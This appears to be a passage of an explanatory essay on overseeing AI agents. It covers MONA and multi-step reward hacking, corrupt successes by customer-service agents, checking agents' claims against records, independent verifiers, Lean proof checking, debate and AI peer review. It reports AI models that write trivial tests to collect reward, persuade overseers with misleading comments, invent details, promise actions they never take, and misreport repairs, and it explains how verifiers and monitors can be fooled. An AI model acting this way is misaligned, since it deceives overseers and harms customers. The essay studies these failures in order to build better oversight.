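In one experiment, a model based on Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The model earned a reward for writing valid and correct tests, however little they covered. After ordinary training, it wrote tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass.

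| | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for valid tests | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Later reward for passing them | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Total in ordinary training** | **2.0** | **1.6** |
| Overseer's approval of the tests | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Total for the first step in MONA** | **1.2** | **1.8** |

With MONA, an easy pass in the second step no longer counts towards the reward for the first, so training favors thorough tests. In the experiment, the MONA policy earned less measured reward than the ordinary one but did much better on held-out, high-quality tests. This protection depends on the overseer judging without the results. When Farquhar and colleagues let the approval depend on outcomes, multi-step reward hacking could return.

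MONA also depends on the overseer judging well. Suppose the policy adds a comment saying that its trivial tests "cover all edge cases", and the overseer raises their approval from 0.2 to 0.9. The trivial tests again score higher, 1.9 to 1.8, and the policy needs only one step to get that result. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve this. The policy still has an incentive to make the overseer believe that a step will turn out well, and letting it explain the step first can make the problem worse.

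*Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) examines an earlier version of the idea by Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In it, a model may think for hours without anyone following its reasoning, as long as it has no contact with the outside world. It then proposes a step, such as sending an email. An overseer audits some proposals before anyone acts on them, and training adjusts only the thinking since the previous step.

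The essay's author concedes that this trains the model to propose steps that look better than they are, and expects the explanations to become more elaborate and sometimes turn into disinformation. Karnofsky replies that such behaviour won't lead to an AI escaping human control, and the author tends to agree. That is a fair defence of a method meant to stop AI systems from gaining power unnoticed, but someone who needs the literature review to be right could still be misled.

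MONA also has a drawback, which is that a policy can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but later proved brilliant. An overseer probably wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for models that can outwit the people checking them, and don't recommend it for today's systems.

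### Successes that break the rules

Overseers easily reward form, but if they looked only at results, they would miss corrupt successes. Cao and colleagues counted these among customer-service agents and recalculated success rates without them. In the retail tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%. Mistral had ranked above Kimi on results alone but ranked below it after the recalculation.

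A GPT-5 judge identified the violations. The researchers reviewed all 131 corrupt successes in the airline tasks and confirmed 94% to 95% of them, depending on the model, though this review can't reveal violations that the judge missed. Many of the violations would matter to a customer. Mistral miscalculated refunds and invented flight details, and GPT-5 repeatedly promised to take an action the customer had agreed to, then didn't take it.

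The outcome check was also flawed. Sometimes the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never got to act and was counted as successful by accident.

Cao and colleagues disqualify a success for any violation, however minor, and list this as a limitation. Results in *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) suggest that the limitation is important. Sharma and colleagues' tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from an agent's instructions and check transcripts against them. They applied it to 424 customer-service transcripts from three models. Of the 58 Claude 3.5 Sonnet transcripts with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

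The most common violation was a message that combined text for the customer with a tool call, which the instructions forbade. It made up 449 of the 723 violations across all 140 Claude transcripts, including those from failed tasks. Some of the 48 may therefore contain no violation more serious than this.

In one of the perfect transcripts, a customer asks the agent to cancel two duplicate bookings, and it does. AgentPex flags four messages that combine text with a tool call, some chatty phrasing (such as a remark that the itinerary "now makes more sense"), and the agent's failure to check the bookings afterwards. Only the missing check could have hidden a real problem, because a cancellation can fail without an error message.

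The workflow score in this table covers rules about the order and combination of actions, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account.

| Model | Text and tool call in one message | Skipped identity check | Workflow score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 449 | 0 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 29 | 0 | 63.7 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 7 | 80.6 |

The model with the best score was the only one that changed accounts without checking who was asking. A developer who trained agents on this score would teach them to prioritize message format over security.

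Overseers can rank rules by what could go wrong if an agent broke the rule and the result still looked right. An agent that skips the identity check will serve honest customers correctly, but it will also serve impostors. An agent that adds up prices itself instead of using the required calculator, as Claude did 11 times, may get one total right and a later one wrong. Combining text with a tool call might disrupt the surrounding software, but it doesn't affect the customer. An overseer can therefore make the identity check a condition of success and leave message format out of the reward.

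A procedural audit can't replace checking the result. Sharma and colleagues used one of AgentPex's scores to predict which tasks had failed, and at the threshold they report, it flagged only 48% of the failures. An auditor often can't tell from a transcript that the database is wrong. The evidence for AgentPex's accuracy is also thin. People reviewed only 13 of the violations it had flagged under that score, though they agreed with all of them.

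### Checking claims against records

Agents often report work that their own logs contradict, so an obvious safeguard is to compare each report with a record the agent didn't write. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, did this for an agent that repairs the software of a live platform and announces each repair. For ten announced code changes, they searched the named file for the protection the agent said it had added. Four changes failed the check.

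Lei and Lei checked only ten claims, and they operate the agent they were checking. None of the four failures is a confirmed case of a missing repair. In two cases the code was in a different file, and in a third it was in a file with the right name but in a directory outside the search. In the fourth, the code does appear in a file with the right name, and Lei and Lei can't reproduce their own verdict. The six passes don't show that the repairs work either, because nobody ran the code.

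Another of their checks required the file to have been last modified at or after the time of the announcement. An agent that repaired the file and then announced the repair, which is the natural order, would fail this check. Overseers need to know what a check tested whether the result is "verification failed" or "PASS", because either result can be uninformative.

Sometimes the record is misleading. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant for a historical archive of 17,807 documents. When an agent searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned 20 of the 4,772 matches and printed "Found 20 document(s)". The agent saw only that text, as would a verifier that compared the agent's answer with the tool's output.

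Jeffries built 40 cases around four kinds of missing information and wrote an incomplete and a complete version of each tool output. Three models answered questions from these outputs. Separately, three verifiers judged one false answer per case, which Jeffries wrote in advance and kept the same for both versions.

| What the incomplete output left out | Agents' answers with a false or unsupported claim, incomplete → complete | False answers accepted by verifiers, incomplete → complete |
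|---|---|---|
| That the search covered only part of a text | 100% → 8% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That more results existed | 62% → 0% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% → 20% | 30 of 30 → 0 of 30 |
| Which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% → 94% | 18 of 30 → 14 of 30 |

In the first three rows, the verifiers reversed all 90 verdicts although the answers hadn't changed. In the last row, the user wanted a scan number, but the output contained only a document number. Most agents passed off the document number as the scan number even when the output labelled it correctly.

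Verifiers also need to be asked whether an answer is correct, rather than whether it is supported. Jeffries took 46 false answers that agents had written from incomplete outputs and gave the verifiers the missing facts. They still accepted 61% when asked whether the answer was supported, but none when asked whether it was correct. Without the missing facts, they accepted 98% even when asked about correctness.

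These results come from one system, with ten constructed cases for each kind of omission. Some of the complete outputs also told the model how to use the added information, so the information alone may not explain the whole effect. But the mechanism is simple enough to expect in other systems. Running the same search again would have returned the same 20 documents, so to catch the error, a verifier needs a different way to check the fact, such as a count taken directly from the database.

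### Independent verifiers

Sion and April (*Who Verifies the Builder?*, 2026) tested whether a separate verifier finds more faults than the tests an agent writes for its own program. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services from written specifications and wrote tests for them. The same model acted as verifier in a fresh conversation. It wrote tests from the specification before it saw the code, and added more afterwards. The researchers ran both sets of tests on versions of the services with planted faults, 46 in all.

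Over five runs, the builder's tests caught 85.1% of the faults and the verifier's caught 95.4%. The verifier did better on 11 faults and the builder on one, and they tied on the other 34. The builder missed faults in behavior it had not thought to test. In the payment service, for example, a customer who retries a payment should not be charged twice, even after logging in again. The builder had programmed this correctly but had no test for it, so its tests passed a version in which the protection ended with the login session.

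GPT-5.5, a verifier from another developer, caught 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests did. Sion and April compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may be weaker at this task. The result still suggests that a fresh context can help without a change of model. It doesn't rule out shared errors, which Zhou found even among judges from different developers.

The builder's programs were correct in every run, so the verifier had no real faults to stop. Its tests would still have blocked the program in 14 of 15 runs, partly because the researchers' software couldn't run some of them. After the researchers corrected for that, the tests would have blocked 8 of the 15. In one run, the builder refused to change its code and explained that the tests were failing because the software had called them without their arguments. An overseer that treated every failed test as proof of a fault would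 have overruled the builder.

### Auditing the overseer

A developer can use outcomes to check an overseer without using them to reward the policy. Suppose an overseer approves 100 plans that report having run a check and 100 that don't. If only 60 of the plans with the report succeed, compared with 80 of those without it, the overseer is giving the report too much credit. The policy should never receive these results. Even correcting the overseer lets some information about outcomes into the reward, and MONA's protection depends on keeping that information out. Outcomes from other systems' work are safer to use because the policy had no part in producing them.

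When outcomes take too long to arrive, a developer can instead test an overseer on solutions with known errors. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) collects long solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. Experts confirmed which solutions were right and described the errors in the others. A developer can use these descriptions to check whether the overseer rejected a solution for the right reason.

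A model's critique can also help overseers find flaws they would otherwise miss. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they also read a model's critique. Breaking an argument into smaller steps makes it easier to check too. A reader can check within minutes whether a trial was randomised, but may need days to check the claim that "the evidence favours supplements".

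### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof is the extreme case of breaking work into small steps. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a program checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic, so fluent writing doesn't affect the result. Unless the checker has a bug, an accepted proof establishes the statement it proves. Lean has had at least one bug that threatened its reliability. People also still have to make sure that the statement proved is the one they meant.

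A post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds but establishes less than readers think.

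Of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. For example, one paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who sees that the paper comes with Lean code could wrongly assume that Lean has checked the conjecture.

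OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, from December 2026, shows how to read machine-checked results. The conjecture was that any smooth space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to refute the conjecture. OpenAI's six papers also state that infinitely many such spheres exist, but readers have to turn to the papers for that claim.

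Checking a statement can be a large job in itself. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions within more than 250,000 lines of AI-written code. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. The post treats the proof itself as the best evidence that the definitions are right, presumably because a wrong one would have made the proof fail somewhere.

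Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the 13 million lines of code used up the memory on the author's computer. The author declined to vouch for the proof until the code compiled on a 96-core machine lent by Anthropic.

### When every step looks sound

Few arguments outside mathematics can meet this standard. Their steps are at best very likely to be right, and small doubts add up. If an argument needs 100 steps, and each has a 99% chance of being right independently of the others, the chance that they are all right is

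0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

An overseer can have good reason to approve each step of a long argument, even though the argument as a whole probably contains an error. Scoring single steps more accurately helps, but the problem returns in longer arguments. If each approved step is 99.9% likely to be correct, an argument of 1,000 steps still probably contains an error.

Researchers have studied a deliberate version of this in debate, where two models argue for different answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Debate relies on false claims being harder to defend than to refute, so that an honest debater can win by showing the judge one flaw. In 2020 Barnes and colleagues described the problem of "obfuscated arguments", in which a flaw exists but neither debater can find it. The honest debater can say only that something must be wrong, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument,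 so the judge can't just believe whoever says it.

One theoretical reply comes from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who in 2023 designed rules for debate under which the honest side can win with a manageable amount of work, even against an opponent with vastly more computing power. Their result covers only questions that the honest side could settle by a step-by-step procedure of reasonable length, so it doesn't help a debater who has the right answer but no such procedure.

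The other reply is experimental. Also in 2023, Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. But much of this research used questions about stories that the judge couldn't read in full. A debater can often settle such a question by quoting the right passage, so these questions rarely call for a hundred-step argument. Kenton and colleagues later found that debate generally beat a single adviser in mathematics, coding and logic as well. Nearly all of their data had no record of where the errors were, so it is hard to tell whether the winning debaters exposed real flaws or merely sounded convincing.

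Recchia and colleagues raise another problem for any overseer who demands reasons. A language model may predict the next word of a document very well without being able to explain its choice. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate can reward the model for choosing that word over the accurate one.

Developers can use prover-verifier games to train models directly to write reasoning that is easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained one model both to write correct solutions and, in a "sneaky" role, to write convincing wrong ones. They trained a weaker model to tell the two apart. The explanations became easier to check, but the solutions were modestly less accurate. The problems were grade-school mathematics, which take only a few steps to solve.

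### Signs of quality in AI peer review

No reviewer has time to check a scientific paper in full, and journals and conferences are receiving more papers than their reviewers can handle. Developers of AI reviewers propose to look for signs of rigour. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) examines 23 recent papers that propose such systems and distinguishes two kinds of filtering that they tend to blur. *Integrity filtering* catches fake citations, plagiarism, and results that the paper's own code doesn't reproduce. *Epistemic filtering* ranks or rejects work by signs of scientific merit, such as whether the researchers registered their analysis in advance or whether others have replicated the result.

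Hullman supports the first use and objects to the second as researchers now practise it. A false effect can replicate repeatedly if every study shares the same measurement error, or if a model saw the test data during training. Studies that are too small can fail to replicate a real effect. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, makes some error rates easier to interpret. But making it a general requirement penalises exploratory work, and researchers can still draw valid conclusions from an analysis chosen after seeing the data if they account for that choice.

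Human reviewers already give preregistration credit without much checking. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles in PLOS journals, in which only 14% had a review that mentioned looking at the registered plan. An AI reviewer could improve on this by comparing every plan with the paper. If it only recorded that a plan exists, it would automate the habit of treating preregistration as a sign of quality.

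A sign can be useful even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for good science. A preregistered plan, like a reported check, deserves credit to the extent that it is more common with right results than with wrong ones. Hullman objects that developers show that AI can detect a sign but just assume that the sign indicates good science. They also tend to forget that once acceptance depends on a sign, researchers will put more effort into producing it and less into things that are harder to measure, such as better theory.

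Baumann and colleagues want a moratorium on AI-written reviews until tests show that authors can't game them. Hullman thinks no reviewer that relies on such signs can pass that test. She also thinks leaving the final decision to people isn't enough, because hurried reviewers tend to follow whatever the system flags. She asks developers to state what each sign is supposed to indicate, which decision it should influence, when it would mislead, and how authors might respond to it.

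She examined two signs this way, using a statistical model fitted to psychology studies. Knowing whether an exact replication had succeeded, or whether the original result was statistically significant, helped to identify studies with a strong signal relative to the noise, but neither helped to identify studies that had the direction of the effect right.
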